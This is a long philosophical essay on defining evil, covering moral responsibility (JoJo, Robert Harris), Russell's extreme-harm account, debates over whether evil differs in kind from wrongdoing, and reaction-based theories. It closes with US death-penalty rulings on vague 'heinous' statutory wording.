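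In a 1987 essay, the philosopher Susan Wolf imagines JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator, Jo the First. JoJo grows up watching his father rule, and as an adult he sends people to torture chambers on a whim. Nobody forces him, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, he says yes. Wolf still thinks that he is not responsible, because his upbringing has left him unable to tell right from wrong. That makes him insane in the sense of the M'Naghten rules, although he has no delusions about who his victims are.

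Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, report that Wolf extends the argument to Nazis and slaveholders, who she says were not fully responsible because their "misguided societies" gave them false values they could not help having. So if responsibility is necessary for evil, Wolf's argument may rule out several clear cases of evil.

Wolf expects her readers to share her judgement of JoJo. Faraci and Shoemaker found that their students didn't, and ran a small survey to check. Ninety students each read one of three stories and rated JoJo's blameworthiness from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

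| Story | Average blame |
|---|---|
| JoJo is a sadistic dictator, with no mention of his childhood | 5.8 |
| JoJo grows up in his father's isolated country | 4.77 |
| The same, but at 21 he spends a year abroad and sees leaders who respect their people | 4.93 |

Nobody who read Wolf's own version thought JoJo was blameless. His childhood reduced how much people blamed him, but the year abroad made no significant difference. Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that people think JoJo should have worked out that cruelty was wrong, but blame him less because this would have been hard for him.

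The survey is weaker evidence about childhood than it looks. The first story describes JoJo himself as "evil and sadistic", while the other two describe only his father that way, and this wording may have influenced some of the students' answers. The survey still shows that Wolf can't assume people agree about JoJo.

*La responsabilité et les limites du mal* (Watson 2012), the French translation of a 1987 essay, describes the real case of Robert Harris at length. In July 1978 Harris and his brother took a car from two sixteen-year-old boys in California to use in a bank robbery. Harris promised not to hurt them, and one of the boys wished him luck. As they walked away, Harris shot them both dead. He laughed about it, and fifteen minutes later he ate what was left of their lunch.

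Watson starts from P. F. Strawson's theory that to hold people responsible is to react to them with attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. Watson understands these attitudes as ways of addressing moral demands to someone. But there seems to be no point in making demands on Harris, who would meet them with silence or contempt. If people we can't reason with are exempt from blame, then extremely evil people are exempt, and the worse a person becomes, the less we can blame him. Watson concludes that a responsible person need not be a possible partner in moral conversation. Harris understands what we are asking of him and has rejected it.

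Watson then describes Harris's childhood. He was born early, after his father kicked his pregnant mother. His father beat him, and his mother came to hate him and kicked him away when he tried to touch her. As a boy he cried when Bambi's mother died. At fourteen he went to a detention centre, where other inmates raped him. Watson finds that this history doesn't cancel our indignation. We feel sympathy for the boy and horror at the man, and can't combine the two. We also have to wonder what we would have become in his place.

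None of this shows that Harris couldn't help it. His sister said that their father had damaged all nine children but that most of them managed fairly normal lives. Watson observes that the story makes us think "no wonder" rather than "it had to happen". If a terrible childhood exempted a killer because it explained how he became one, someone with a happy childhood who kills for fun would be exempt too. He must also have become that way somehow, perhaps through his genes or a fault in his brain, and he didn't choose those either. If an explanation is enough to exempt a person, nobody would count as doing evil once psychologists could explain everyone's actions.

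Michael McKenna replies to Watson in *The limits of evil and the role of moral address* (1998). As Wallace (2019) reports the argument in *Responsibility and the Limits of Good and Evil*, Harris must understand our values to mock them, so he can belong to the moral community and we can blame him. Wallace agrees that Harris is to blame but thinks we may reasonably stop addressing him. Children who have repeatedly told a cheat to stop may no longer let him play, but this doesn't mean they have excused him.

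### Three ways to treat an impaired wrongdoer

When an agent's mind or upbringing casts doubt on his responsibility, a philosopher can say that his act was not evil, that the act was evil but he is excused, or that he is responsible after all. These answers lead to different verdicts even in the clear cases.

| Agent | "Not evil" | "Evil act, excused agent" | "Responsible after all" |
|---|---|---|---|
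| Torturer who is a psychopath | Not evil | Evil, but not to blame | Evil, and to blame |
| Ideologue who grew up on propaganda | Not evil | Evil, but not to blame | Evil, perhaps with less blame |
| Slaveholder who could have known better | Evil | Evil, and to blame | Evil, and to blame |
| Man who takes his neighbour for a demon | Not evil | Evil, unless the definition adds a condition | Not evil |

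The desk killer knows what he is doing and nothing is wrong with his mind. All three answers therefore count him as evil, so he does not appear here.

The first answer follows if responsibility is necessary for evil and impairment removes it. It gives the right result for the man with the delusion, but it may not count the acts of the torturer and the ideologue as evil. The second answer does count them as evil, because it drops the responsibility condition. Its defenders then have to explain why the deluded man's attack wasn't evil, perhaps by requiring that the agent know he is hurting a person. The second answer also weakens the connection between evil and condemnation, since we would be calling an act evil without blaming anyone for it.

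The third answer keeps the clear cases without giving up the condition. It requires that most impairments make doing right harder but not impossible, and so reduce blame without removing it. That fits the JoJo survey and what most people feel about Harris. It is less convincing about the Hittite lord or the Aztec priests, who had little chance of knowing better. For them we might borrow the second answer and say that human sacrifice was an evil practice, but that we should not call its priests evildoers. Card takes a similar view of atrocities when she calls an institution's rules inexcusable without saying the same of everyone who follows them.

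## Evil as extreme wrongdoing, or as a different kind of wrong

A torturer is responsible for the harm he does, unlike a hurricane, but a liar may be just as responsible for his lies. Most of the philosophers discussed so far add some ingredient, such as an evil motive or a missing restraint, to explain what makes the torturer worse. Luke Russell thinks this is unnecessary. He defines an evil act as an extreme culpable wrong, so the difference between evil and ordinary wrongdoing is roughly one of degree.

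### Extreme harm to at least one person

"Extreme" could refer to several things. Barry points out in *Extremity of Vice and the Character of Evil* that even a vice can be extreme in two ways. It can be very strong, like a man's constant craving to annoy his neighbour, or it can have a terrible object, like a faint wish to see the neighbour tortured. A definition of evil that required extreme feelings would leave out the desk killer, who has no strong wish to hurt anybody.

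Russell ties extremity to harm instead. His 2014 book requires a suitable connection between an evil act and a grave harm. Crofts quotes the fuller definition from *Being Evil* (2020), which makes an act evil if it meets either of these conditions:

1. The act is a wrong that does extreme harm to at least one individual, and the wrongdoer is "fully culpable for that harm in its extremity".
2. The act has a suitable connection to such a harm, whether the harm happens or is only possible, and the wrongdoer is fully culpable for the act.

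The words "in its extremity" seem to exclude people whose small wrongs have freakish results. Suppose a man shoves a woman in a bus queue, and the fall disables her for life because she has a rare bone disease he couldn't have known about. He is to blame for shoving her but not for such a terrible injury.

Russell's definition counts the sadistic torturer, the slaveholder and the desk killer as evil for the same reason, even if they share no motive. Each does extreme harm: the torturer to one stranger, the slaveholder to each mother whose child he sells, and the desk killer to the people he sends to their deaths, knowing where the trains are going.

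According to Crofts, Russell thinks that historians have thoroughly debunked Arendt's portrait of Eichmann as a thoughtless man without malice. Russell still accepts her idea that people with ordinary motives can do evil. On his definition, organising the deportations was evil whether Eichmann was a careerist or a fanatic. Russell does think malice can make a wrong worse, but a jealous man's spiteful remark isn't evil, because it does hardly any harm.

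The definition has more trouble with Dave, who got drunk after his friend's death, drove home and killed a family of five. He may not be fully culpable for the deaths, which he neither wanted nor expected. But the second condition requires only that he be fully culpable for the act, and he chose to drive. He also culpably produced the deaths, which is one of the connections Russell lists in 2014. Unless Dave's grief counts as a partial excuse, it seems Russell must call the drive evil, as Card does. Russell could avoid this by making both conditions depend on how far the agent is to blame for the harm he did or risked.

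### Is "evil" a thin word?

Russell thinks that when we call an act evil, we say very little about the psychology of the person who did it. Wilby (2022) argues in *The Thin Moral Concept of Evil* that we say very little about the act either.

Wilby relies on the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between thick and thin moral concepts. Thick concepts, such as courage and selfishness, both evaluate and describe. If you hear that your new flatmate is selfish, you can guess that they will take more than their share. Thin concepts, such as right and wrong, evaluate but hardly describe. Wilby thinks evil is a thin concept that marks the far end of the scale of bad and wrong things.

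Wilby's first argument is about grammar. People tend to say "absolutely evil" and not "very evil", just as they say "absolutely huge" and not "very huge". Adjectives used this way usually mark an extreme. Calling a house huge instead of big adds no new kind of information, and Wilby thinks the same is true of calling an act evil instead of wrong.

This argument is suggestive but weak, because people also say "absolutely unique", and uniqueness isn't the far end of any scale. Barry also regards "evil", in the strict sense, as a superlative, yet in *Evil and Moral Psychology* (2013) he concludes that evil differs in kind from the merely bad. Since Barry and Wilby draw opposite conclusions from the same observation, the grammar probably doesn't settle the question.

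Wilby's other argument is that people apply the word "evil" very widely. They use it for the devil and for a psychopath whom a doctor could describe without mentioning devils, and for slavery and secret police forces as well as individual killers. If all these uses express one concept, that concept can't have much descriptive content. Wilby adds that people who disagree about whether evil exists must share some idea of what it is. He thinks that, if pressed, they would at least agree that evil things lie at the extreme end of moral evaluation.

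That seems right, but it makes Wilby's account more like a statement of the problem than a solution. The account resembles Formosa's description of evil acts as "above and beyond" mere wrongness. We can't use it to judge the torturer, the slaveholder or anyone else until we add a view about which acts are extremely wrong.

Wilby considers the worry that a bad society could use such a thin concept to condemn good people. For example, slaveholders might have called Harriet Tubman evil because she threatened their whole moral order by escaping slavery and returning repeatedly to guide others to freedom. Wilby replies that societies differ less about extremes than we might expect. He thinks that people everywhere tend to see great cruelty as extremely wrong, and that cruel societies have to hide their cruelty or deny that its victims are fully human.

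His other reply is more convincing. People have also called good acts "bad", but we say they were mistaken rather than give up the word. The slaveholders who condemned Tubman may have understood what "evil" means and applied it to the wrong person.

### Does "extreme" explain anything?

Defining evil as "extremely wrong" is enough for someone who, like Wilby, only wants to say what the word means. But Russell wants to explain which acts are evil, so Formosa's objection to empty definitions applies to him. In *Evils, Wrongs and Dignity*, Formosa considers the idea that in an evil act the perpetrator acts very badly and the victim suffers, or would probably suffer, a significant harm. He rejects it as too general because it doesn't explain what counts as acting very badly or what makes a harm significant.

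Russell's definition is more informative than this. It measures extremity by the harm to a single person, so it correctly excludes a prank that mildly annoys a billion people. But we still need to know which harms are extreme. Crofts suspects that Russell might exclude some of the domestic violence that Card includes. Without a way to settle such cases, we may decide that a harm is extreme because we already think the act was evil. Russell could borrow Card's standard, the loss of the basics of a tolerable life, but then his view would be very close to hers.

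It is also unclear where extreme wrongdoing begins. A kidnapper who locks a man in a cellar and lets him out after ten minutes has done something wrong, but if he keeps the man there for ten years, he has done evil. It would be absurd to pick one minute as the point when the kidnapping became evil.

This vagueness is no reason to reject the definition, just as the vagueness of "bald" is no reason to give up that word. Barry, discussing evil persons, thinks an analysis is better if it leaves controversial cases controversial. We can also condemn the kidnapper more strongly the longer he keeps the man, and nothing dramatic has to happen when we start calling what he does "evil". This is a reply to the objection that "evil" is our harshest word and a vague line would decide who deserves it.

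Definitions that require something besides extremity usually have the same difficulty, because they also rely on terms without sharp boundaries. Calder requires a significant harm, and Garrard requires reasons of the first importance. Steiner's definition doesn't have to specify how much harm is enough because it ignores harm, but as a result it counts a trivial lie that the liar enjoys telling as evil.

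### Small wrongs to many people

Crofts objects that Russell's definition is too narrow because it requires extreme harm to at least one individual. She suggests that when companies pollute or sell highly addictive prescription drugs, their disregard for humanity in the pursuit of profit could be a form of evil.

These examples are less of a problem than they seem, because many of the harms aren't small. Suppose a factory releases a chemical that gives each of ten million people a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying of cancer. We should expect about a hundred deaths. The people who die have suffered extreme harm, even if nobody can ever tell which cancers the factory caused. Russell's definition requires an individual victim, but not one we can name. Addictive drugs also ruin and kill particular people.

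Crofts's objection is stronger when she turns to collective wrongdoing. In a large company, one manager may choose the cheaper chemical, another may shelve the safety report, and a third may persuade the regulator not to visit. If a hundred people die as a result, perhaps none of the managers is fully culpable for the deaths. Russell's definition may then imply that nobody did evil, although the company killed these people to save money. Crofts accepts that Russell could fairly say that collective wrongdoing wasn't his subject.

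The second condition in Russell's definition already covers failed attempts, since a possible extreme harm is enough. It also seems to make the first condition unnecessary, because anyone who culpably does extreme harm is connected to that harm. It would be clearer to define an evil act as a culpable wrong with the right connection to extreme harm. Most of the disagreement would then be about which connections count.

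### How many "very"s make an evil?

Many philosophers think Russell's approach misses something important. Garrard and McNaughton call the view that evil is only extreme wrong or harm "assimilationism", and their own view "distinctivism". In *Moral Monsters and Saints* (2002), Haybron supports a difference in kind by appealing to the intuition that we can put "as many 'very's as you like" in front of "wrong" or "bad" and still fall short of "evil". Barry lists four other philosophers who made similar claims about evil persons in 2002 alone, including Garrard, de Wijze and Steiner.

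Haybron is right that "very, very wrong" sounds feeble as a description of Auschwitz. But "very, very warm" also sounds feeble for molten iron, although the iron's heat differs from a warm bath's only in amount. We have separate words for extremes because extremes matter to us, so having the word "evil" doesn't show whether evil differs in kind from other wrongs.

In *A Conception of Evil*, Formosa suggests another reason why "very wrong" seems inadequate, namely that the phrase might be accurate but disrespectful to the victims. If so, Haybron's observation is about tact rather than the nature of evil. Formosa concludes only that we shouldn't assume evil differs in kind from wrongdoing before comparing particular theories of each, so Haybron could still be right.

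Better evidence about how people use the word "evil" might help. According to *The Relationship Between Judgments of Evil and Punishment Judgments*, psychologists have done little research on whether people judge the most shocking crimes to be evil as well as wrong. When researchers ask people whether evil acts and evil persons exist, the average answer is only slightly above the middle of the scale, but people do call particular offenders evil after reading about what they did. This suggests that they find the word useful, but not that they think evil is something other than extreme wrongdoing.

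### Three tests for a difference in kind

Philosophers disagree about whether evil differs in kind from ordinary wrongdoing, and about what a difference in kind is. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry compares three influential proposals.

Steiner requires evil acts to have an extra quality that is "completely absent" from ordinary wrongs. Garrard uses the same test, and so did Russell when he challenged them both in 2007. Ordinary wrongs must not have the quality to any degree. Otherwise, doing extreme harm would pass the test too easily, and even Russell's own view would make evil different in kind from ordinary wrongdoing.

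By this test, Steiner's and Garrard's definitions make evil different in kind. The extra quality is the wrongdoer's pleasure for Steiner, and complete insensitivity to a weighty moral reason for Garrard. Russell accepts this but argues that neither definition is plausible. He thinks plausible definitions require a connection to extreme harm. Since ordinary wrongs often do a little harm, he concludes that evil is probably not different in kind.

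In 2013 Calder objected that the extra-ingredient test is too strict. Under this test, two things differ in kind only if one has a quality that is absent from every instance of the other. Losing a husband is essential to being a widow, but some orphans have lost husbands too, so widows and orphans would not differ in kind, which is absurd.

Calder instead proposes that two concepts differ in kind if they don't share all their essential properties, the features that every instance must have. For example, the concepts of widow and orphan differ in kind because a widow must have lost a husband and an orphan need not have. Similarly, Calder thinks that an evildoer must intend significant harm to his victim, whereas someone can act wrongly by cheating, lying or taking risks without intending any harm.

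Calder's own definition of evil passes his test but fails Steiner's. It requires both grave harm and an intention to cause that harm for an unworthy goal. On Calder's view, the failed bomber does something wrong but not evil, because he has the intention but does no harm. The negligent driver does the harm without intending it. Since each ingredient appears in some ordinary wrongs, neither is extra in Steiner's sense. But both are essential to evil and not to wrongdoing, which is enough to pass Calder's test.

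Hallie Liberto and Fred Harrington argued in 2016 that two concepts can differ even if they share all their essential properties. Their example is altruism and heroism. They suggest that both altruistic and heroic acts are done for the sake of other people and involve some sacrifice or risk to the agent. But an act is more altruistic the more the agent does it for others, and more heroic the more she sacrifices or risks.

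Suppose Anna gives blood purely to help strangers, and Ben runs into a burning house partly to save a child and partly to get on television. Both acts are altruistic and heroic, but Anna's is more altruistic and Ben's is more heroic. Liberto and Harrington call this difference "quality of emphasis distinctness". They think someone who accepts Card's definition could say that the amount of harm determines how evil an act is but not how wrong it is.

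If we add the assumption that greater harm makes for greater evil, the results of the three tests for Russell's definition depend on how harm is related to wrongness. We can leave blame out of the comparison, because ordinary wrongs can be blameworthy too.

| Test | Some wrongs do no harm | Every wrong does some harm, but other things also affect how wrong it is | Harm alone makes acts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
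| Extra ingredient | Same kind | Same kind | Same kind |
| Essential properties | Different in kind | Same kind | Same kind |
| Different emphasis | Different in kind | Different in kind | Same kind |

The example of a harmless lie explains the first column. If such a lie is wrong, then harm is essential to evil but not to wrongdoing, and by Calder's test the two differ in kind. Russell's definition, which was supposed to make evil just a very great wrong, would then support the view that evil is a different kind of wrong.

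The middle column is for people who think the lie must do some harm, perhaps by damaging trust. They can still hold that wrongness also depends on other things. For example, deliberately cheating a friend out of £50 may be a greater wrong than carelessly losing £500 of the friend's money. Harm would then determine how evil an act is without determining how wrong it is, as Liberto and Harrington require.

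Calder argues against their account in a 2019 chapter, *Evil and Wrongdoing*, and the account does seem too generous. A lie's costliness depends on how much money people lose by it, which doesn't determine how great a lie it is. By the emphasis test, costly lies would therefore differ in kind from lies, but they are only lies that cost people a lot. Liberto and Harrington could accept this and say they meant a modest kind of difference. But then passing their test wouldn't show that evil has the special character Haybron has in mind.

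Calder's test has a similar weakness. It counts loud music as different in kind from music, because loud music must be loud and music need not be, although this is an ordinary difference in degree. Calder could reply that all music has volume and loud music has more of it. This reply works, but it makes the dispute about evil depend on whether all wrongs involve some harm, which is a question about wrongness.

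### What theories of wrongness imply

Formosa reaches a similar conclusion by asking what sort of evil would fit deliberately simple versions of three major theories of wrongness.

On a utilitarian theory, evil acts would just produce much more unhappiness than other wrongs, so Formosa concludes that this theory fits best with the view that evil differs from other wrongs only in degree.

A Kantian theory can treat evil either as extreme wrongdoing or as a different kind of wrong. Formosa starts from Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means, which he takes to protect their capacity to make their own choices. If John breaks a promise to meet Mary for coffee, having never meant to keep it, he treats her merely as a means. He also does so if he abducts and tortures her, but this does far more damage to her capacity to run her own life. On this simple version, the difference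 is one of degree. But it would also make it evil to kill a pedestrian by careless driving, and Formosa thinks a better version would consider the wrongdoer's motives and intentions as well. Evil would then involve something besides greater disrespect, which he counts as a difference in kind.

On a virtue theory, an act is wrong if a virtuous person would not characteristically do it. Formosa uses Aristotle's account, which separates injuries that nobody could reasonably expect from those that come from a mistake, from a passion such as anger, or from deliberate choice. Aristotle thinks only deliberate choice shows that a person is vicious. If evil acts are those that only a vicious person would do, they require deliberation and a vicious character, which ordinary wrongs need not involve. So Formosa thinks a virtue theory is compatible only with a difference in kind between evil and ordinary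 wrongdoing.

His conclusion about virtue theory depends on which test we use. He says that ordinary wrongs *need not* have the extra features, which is enough for Calder's test. Steiner's requires that they *never* have them, but a burglar who spends a month planning to steal a television harms someone after long deliberation. This example also shows that Aristotle's distinction can't define evil without a requirement of grave harm.

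### What depends on the dispute

The dispute might matter for punishment. Wilby quotes the philosopher Louis Pojman, who imagines a society that ranks its crimes and its punishments by severity and matches the two lists. If evil is just extreme wrongdoing, it belongs at the top of the list of crimes, and people who support the death penalty may want to pair it with the harshest punishment. If evil is a different kind of wrong, it may not belong on the same list and might call for a separate response.

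Matthew Kramer thinks that some evil crimes, though not all, are so monstrous that a community defiles itself by letting the criminal live, and that execution removes the stain. Wilby notes that Kramer treats monstrous evil as different in kind from other evil, and also distinguishes evil from ordinary wrongdoing. Josef Fritzl, the Austrian who kept his daughter in a cellar for twenty-four years and repeatedly raped her, falls in the middle category, as evil but not monstrously evil. If his crimes aren't monstrous, it is hard to see how monstrous crimes differ in kind from his, rather than just being more horrific.

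Neither view implies a particular punishment. Someone who agrees with Russell can rank evil as the worst wrongdoing and still think that no state should execute anybody. Someone who thinks evil is different in kind can also oppose the death penalty. Wilby does, even though he thinks that evil is in some sense "off the scale" of wrongness.

Wilby compares evil with philosophical scepticism. If you doubt that a friend will turn up for lunch, your doubt is ordinary, however strong it is. If she arrives and you seriously wonder whether she is a hologram, you have begun to doubt the things that let you settle ordinary doubts. He thinks evil acts threaten morality in a similar way, because no recognisable moral system could survive if people treated such acts as normal.

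This comparison would give "different in kind" a practical meaning, but it doesn't pick out the right acts. If everyone treated lying promises as normal, promising would collapse, but a single lying promise isn't evil. Slavery was normal for centuries in societies with recognisable moral systems, including laws, duties and ideas of honour.

The dispute might also affect priorities. Card wants activists to put evils such as domestic violence ahead of unequal pay. A difference in kind doesn't by itself justify this ranking, since altruism and heroism differ in kind and neither always comes first. Card's priorities follow more directly from the claim that victims of violence lose the basics of a tolerable life, and Russell could accept that claim while still holding that evil is extreme wrongdoing.

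## Defining evil by the reaction it provokes

Anyone who defines evil as extreme wrongdoing has to explain which wrongs are extreme, and one way is to look at how people respond to them. Most people who hear about a burglary feel sorry for the victim. When they hear what Lawrence Singleton did to Mary Vincent, they recoil, and many say they can't understand how anyone could do it. Formosa calls definitions that rely on such responses "audience response theories."

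### What a decent person cannot imagine doing

Besides defining evil by motive, Singer offers a test. An evil act, he says, is so horrendous that "no ordinary decent reasonable human being" can conceive of doing it. The agent must also act deliberately and know what he is doing. Singer thinks most people can conceive of themselves lying, robbing a shop or even killing someone, but not of chaining a man by his feet to a truck and dragging him along a rough road until he dies. White men in Texas did this to James Byrd Jr. in 1998 because he was black.

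Singer says that a decent person cannot conceive of doing an evil act. Novelists and actors can picture torture in great detail, so "conceive" presumably means something like seeing an act as a thing one might really do. Sympathy for the victim stops a decent person from seeing an evil act this way. Singer doesn't mean that it would be self-contradictory to suppose that one did it, and he sets aside physically impossible feats such as jumping over the moon, which are easy to imagine.

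The test gives good answers in some cases that are difficult for other definitions. Many parents can imagine pushing two strangers off an overloaded raft to save a daughter, so the father who does this is not doing evil. Many people can imagine getting drunk after a friend's death and driving home, so Dave isn't doing evil either. But no decent person can imagine planting a bomb in a crowded room, so doing that is evil even if the police find the bomb in time. Singer's two accounts conflict when the bomb is found in time, because his motive definition requires an evil act to cause immense suffering.

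The desk killer is a harder case, since anyone can imagine drawing up a railway timetable. To get the right verdict, we have to ask whether a decent person can imagine drawing up a timetable for trains she knows are taking people to their deaths. This seems a fair way to apply the test, since Singer requires that evildoers know what they are doing.

The test is too broad on its own. Few decent adults can imagine mocking a stranger's stammer until he gives up ordering his coffee, but most of us would call this cruel rather than evil. Singer could answer that this isn't horrendous, but then we need to know which acts are horrendous before we ask what anyone can imagine doing.

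### Slavery and the police battalion

In 1850 a respectable man in Charleston could easily conceive of owning people, because his neighbours owned them. If the standard is what ordinary decent people of the time could conceive of doing, slavery in South Carolina was not evil. Singer can't accept this, since he gives "Slavery is evil" as an example of a true statement.

Counting the enslaved among the ordinary decent people does not help much. They had every reason to hate being slaves, but the test is what people can imagine doing, and many freed slaves in ancient Rome bought slaves of their own.

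Suppose instead that decent people today set the standard. Few of them can imagine buying a child at an auction, but many will admit, if asked, that they probably would have owned slaves had they grown up in a planter's family. If that counts as conceiving of owning slaves, then slaveholding isn't evil by this test. If it doesn't count, the test depends only on what people could do with the values they have now, and a proslavery clergyman could have used it with his own values to condemn anyone who helped slaves rebel.

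Massacres raise the same difficulty. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes a battalion of German reserve policemen, most of them middle-aged men from Hamburg. In July 1942 their commander told them they had to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a village in Poland. He offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen of nearly five hundred stepped forward, and by evening the battalion had shot some 1,500 people. Browning thinks many of the men went along because they didn't want to look weak or leave the shooting to their comrades.

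Singer quotes the psychiatrist Robert Simon's conclusion that ordinary people "devoted to their families, their religion, and their country" can inflict horrible harm on those they dehumanise. This doesn't strictly contradict Singer's test, because people sometimes do things they could never have imagined doing. The day before the shootings, most of the policemen probably couldn't have imagined taking part. But after reading Browning, many decent people can imagine being one of the men who didn't step forward. Singer's test then absurdly implies that the massacre would stop being evil because they had learned how it happened.

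### An ideally decent person

A defender of the test can reply that these readers are only imagining how they might lose their decency. The test concerns what someone can do while remaining decent, and nobody can remain decent while shooting children or selling them. On this view the test refers to an ideal, so what most people in Charleston could imagine is irrelevant.

We then need to know what makes a person ideally decent. If "ideally decent" means that she would never do evil, the definition is circular, since we have to know which acts are evil before we can tell who is decent. If it means that she would never do anything wrong, the definition is far too wide, because she couldn't conceive of herself telling a selfish lie, and the lie would therefore count as evil. The test needs someone who might lie or steal but would never do evil, and it is hard to describe such a person without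 using the word "evil".

Singer denies that his test is "in any way circular". He argues that people need a moral sense to understand evil, and that they apply the test to acts they already think are wrong. This much is not circular, because someone can recognise a wrong without having the concept of evil. He also partly describes decent people without mentioning evil, as having "normal capacities for empathy and sympathy".

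But slaveholders had these capacities too. They grieved for their own children and nursed their sick friends, but they lacked sympathy for the people they owned. To exclude them, we could require that a decent person know the relevant facts and sympathise fully with everyone her act affects. An act would then be evil if no such person could bring herself to do it.

This seems the best version of the test. Under it, slavery and the shootings at Józefów were evil, whatever people thought at the time, and it isn't circular. But it needs an exception for justified acts, because someone who felt a soldier's pain as keenly as her own might be unable to amputate his leg without an anaesthetic.

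However, this version no longer depends on how anybody actually reacts. To decide what the ideal person could not do, we have to consider how much the victims would suffer and how poor the reasons are for making them suffer, which are the features Card and Garrard use to define evil. If these features explain why the ideal person refuses, her refusal is a sign that the act is evil and not what makes it evil.

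### Horror and mystery

Garrard and McNaughton appeal to a feeling instead of a failure of imagination. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry, they think the concept of evil picks out the wrongs to which we respond with "moral horror". This avoids the difficulty about Browning's readers, who can imagine themselves in the battalion and be horrified that they can.

Horror has weaknesses too, because it depends a good deal on distance and on whose side people are on. Singer cites Iris Chang's book on the Japanese army's massacre of Chinese civilians at Nanking in 1937. The New York Times and other newspapers reported it at the time, but Singer says that the world "simply wasn't interested", perhaps because both the killers and the victims were Asian. Chang remarks that the worst acts can seem banal within minutes if they happen far enough away. Some Nazis living in Nanking were horrified,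 and one of them called the killers "bestial machinery". His horror was appropriate, but it didn't depend on any general concern for human life.

If evil is whatever actually horrifies people, then the massacre was more evil in Nanking than in New York. Garrard and McNaughton would surely prefer to say that evil acts deserve horror, whether or not anyone feels it. But then we need to know why they deserve it. Garrard answers that these acts come from a particularly despicable kind of motivation, which in her own theory is the agent's deafness to the weightiest moral reasons.

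Horror would then be like the rash in measles. Doctors first grouped patients by their rashes, but an illness is measles only if a particular virus causes it. Some people carry the virus before any rash appears, and many rashes have other causes. Similarly, horror can help us collect the first examples of evil without being part of the definition.

Others define evil by our inability to understand it. The historian Inga Clendinnen thinks that calling an act evil means saying it defies explanation. She concludes that we should give up the word, because using it dismisses what historians ought to explain. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg also believes that evil acts are essentially incomprehensible, but he doesn't think this is a reason to abandon the concept.

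Philip Cole, who sides with Clendinnen, discusses the murder of two-year-old James Bulger in England in 1993. Two ten-year-old boys, Robert Thompson and Jon Venables, abducted, tortured and killed him. Genes and upbringing don't fully explain the murder, since other boys with similar genes and upbringings do little harm. Cole thinks people call the murder evil to fill this gap, but that doing so only restates the mystery or, worse, blames the murder on supernatural forces.

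Garrard and Russell reply that "evil" can be part of an explanation. If evil acts come from a particular kind of motivation, learning that an act was evil tells us something about why the agent did it. Similarly, learning that a fire was arson rules out faulty wiring, even though it doesn't tell us who lit the fire or why.

Slavery is a more direct objection to the view that evil must be incomprehensible. It is easy to understand a planter who wants his cotton picked cheaply, or an official who wants a promotion. The view also has the same absurd result as Singer's test, because every good history of a massacre would make the massacre less evil by helping us understand it.

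What people find inconceivable also changes over time. John Grote, a Cambridge philosopher who died in 1866, wrote that an organisation designed to produce evil or pain was "an entire incongruity or impossibility". Singer infers that Grote's generation could not have conceived of the Nazi genocide. Yet Grote was already twenty when Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire. The plantations had caused enormous pain, and perhaps Grote could overlook them because they were designed to produce sugar.

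Feinberg's view is more plausible if "incomprehensible" means that we can't see the agent's reason as any reason at all for what he did. We know that a kidnapper tortures children for ransom out of greed, but we can't understand how anyone could see money as a reason to do that. A slaveholder may be incomprehensible to us in the same sense. But his neighbours understood him well, and to show that they were wrong we would have to argue, as Garrard does, that a child's life cancels the reason that money provides.

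### "Vile" and "heinous" in court

American courts have had to decide whether words that express revulsion can pick out the worst crimes. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that states were imposing the death penalty arbitrarily. States that wanted to keep it had to set clear standards for which murders qualified, and many listed "aggravating circumstances", at least one of which had to apply before a court could sentence a murderer to death. Most of Georgia's were matters of fact, such as killing for money or killing a police officer, but one covered murders that were "outrageously or wantonly vile, horrible or inhuman" because the killer had tortured the victim, shown a depraved mind or committed an aggravated battery (a severe physical attack).

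Robert Godfrey's wife had left him after twenty-eight years of marriage. In September 1977 he shot her through the window of her mother's trailer, struck his fleeing eleven-year-old daughter with the gun and then shot his mother-in-law. Both women died instantly. Godfrey called the sheriff and told an officer he had done "a hideous crime". The prosecutor told the jury three times that the state was not alleging torture or aggravated battery. The jury still found the murders vile, horrible and inhuman, and sentenced him to death.

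In *Godfrey v. Georgia* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the death sentences by a vote of six to three. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that "a person of ordinary sensibility" could fairly describe almost every murder in these words. This person resembles Singer's decent human being, and his reaction doesn't help a jury because nearly all murders revolt him. The Georgia courts had previously limited the provision by requiring torture or serious physical abuse before death, but they had not done so in Godfrey's case. A separate opinion in the Court's *Davis v. Georgia* (1981) objected that the wording was so broad that it invited juries to impose death for every murder.

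Oklahoma used the phrase "especially heinous, atrocious, or cruel". William Cartwright, a disgruntled former employee of Hugh and Charma Riddle, shot Hugh dead in the couple's home, then slit Charma's throat and stabbed her with a hunting knife they had given him for Christmas. She survived. The state argued that these facts plainly fitted the phrase, whatever its exact limits. In *Maynard v. Cartwright* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument because, however shocking the facts were, the words did not specify what a jury had to find. The Court also found that adding "especially" did not narrow the phrase, which resembles Haybron's view that no number of "very"s can turn "wrong" into "evil".

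States could keep such words by giving them a narrower meaning. Arizona's law referred to "especially heinous, cruel, or depraved" murders. The state's highest court held that a murder was depraved if the killer relished it, or if he was indifferent to the victim's suffering and showed signs of pleasure in the killing. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this definition in *Walton v. Arizona* (1990). Cruelty depended on the victim's mental anguish or physical pain. According to the Arizona Courts' guide to the provision, pleas for help and defensive wounds can be evidence of it.

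Idaho's law referred to "utter disregard for human life", which the state's courts interpreted as describing a "cold-blooded, pitiless slayer". Thomas Creech, already serving life sentences for murder, had beaten and kicked a disabled fellow prisoner to death. In *Arave v. Creech* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld Idaho's interpretation seven to two. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that "pejorative adjectives" such as "heinous" describe a crime as a whole, while "cold-blooded" and "pitiless" describe whether the killer felt anything for his victim. She quoted an English judge's remark that a man's state of mind is as much a fact as "the state of his digestion".

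| State's wording | Narrower meaning | Supreme Court's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia: "outrageously or wantonly vile, horrible or inhuman" | Torture or serious physical abuse, but not applied to Godfrey | Too vague without the narrower meaning |
| Oklahoma: "especially heinous, atrocious, or cruel" | Torture or serious physical abuse, but only after Cartwright's case | Too vague without the narrower meaning |
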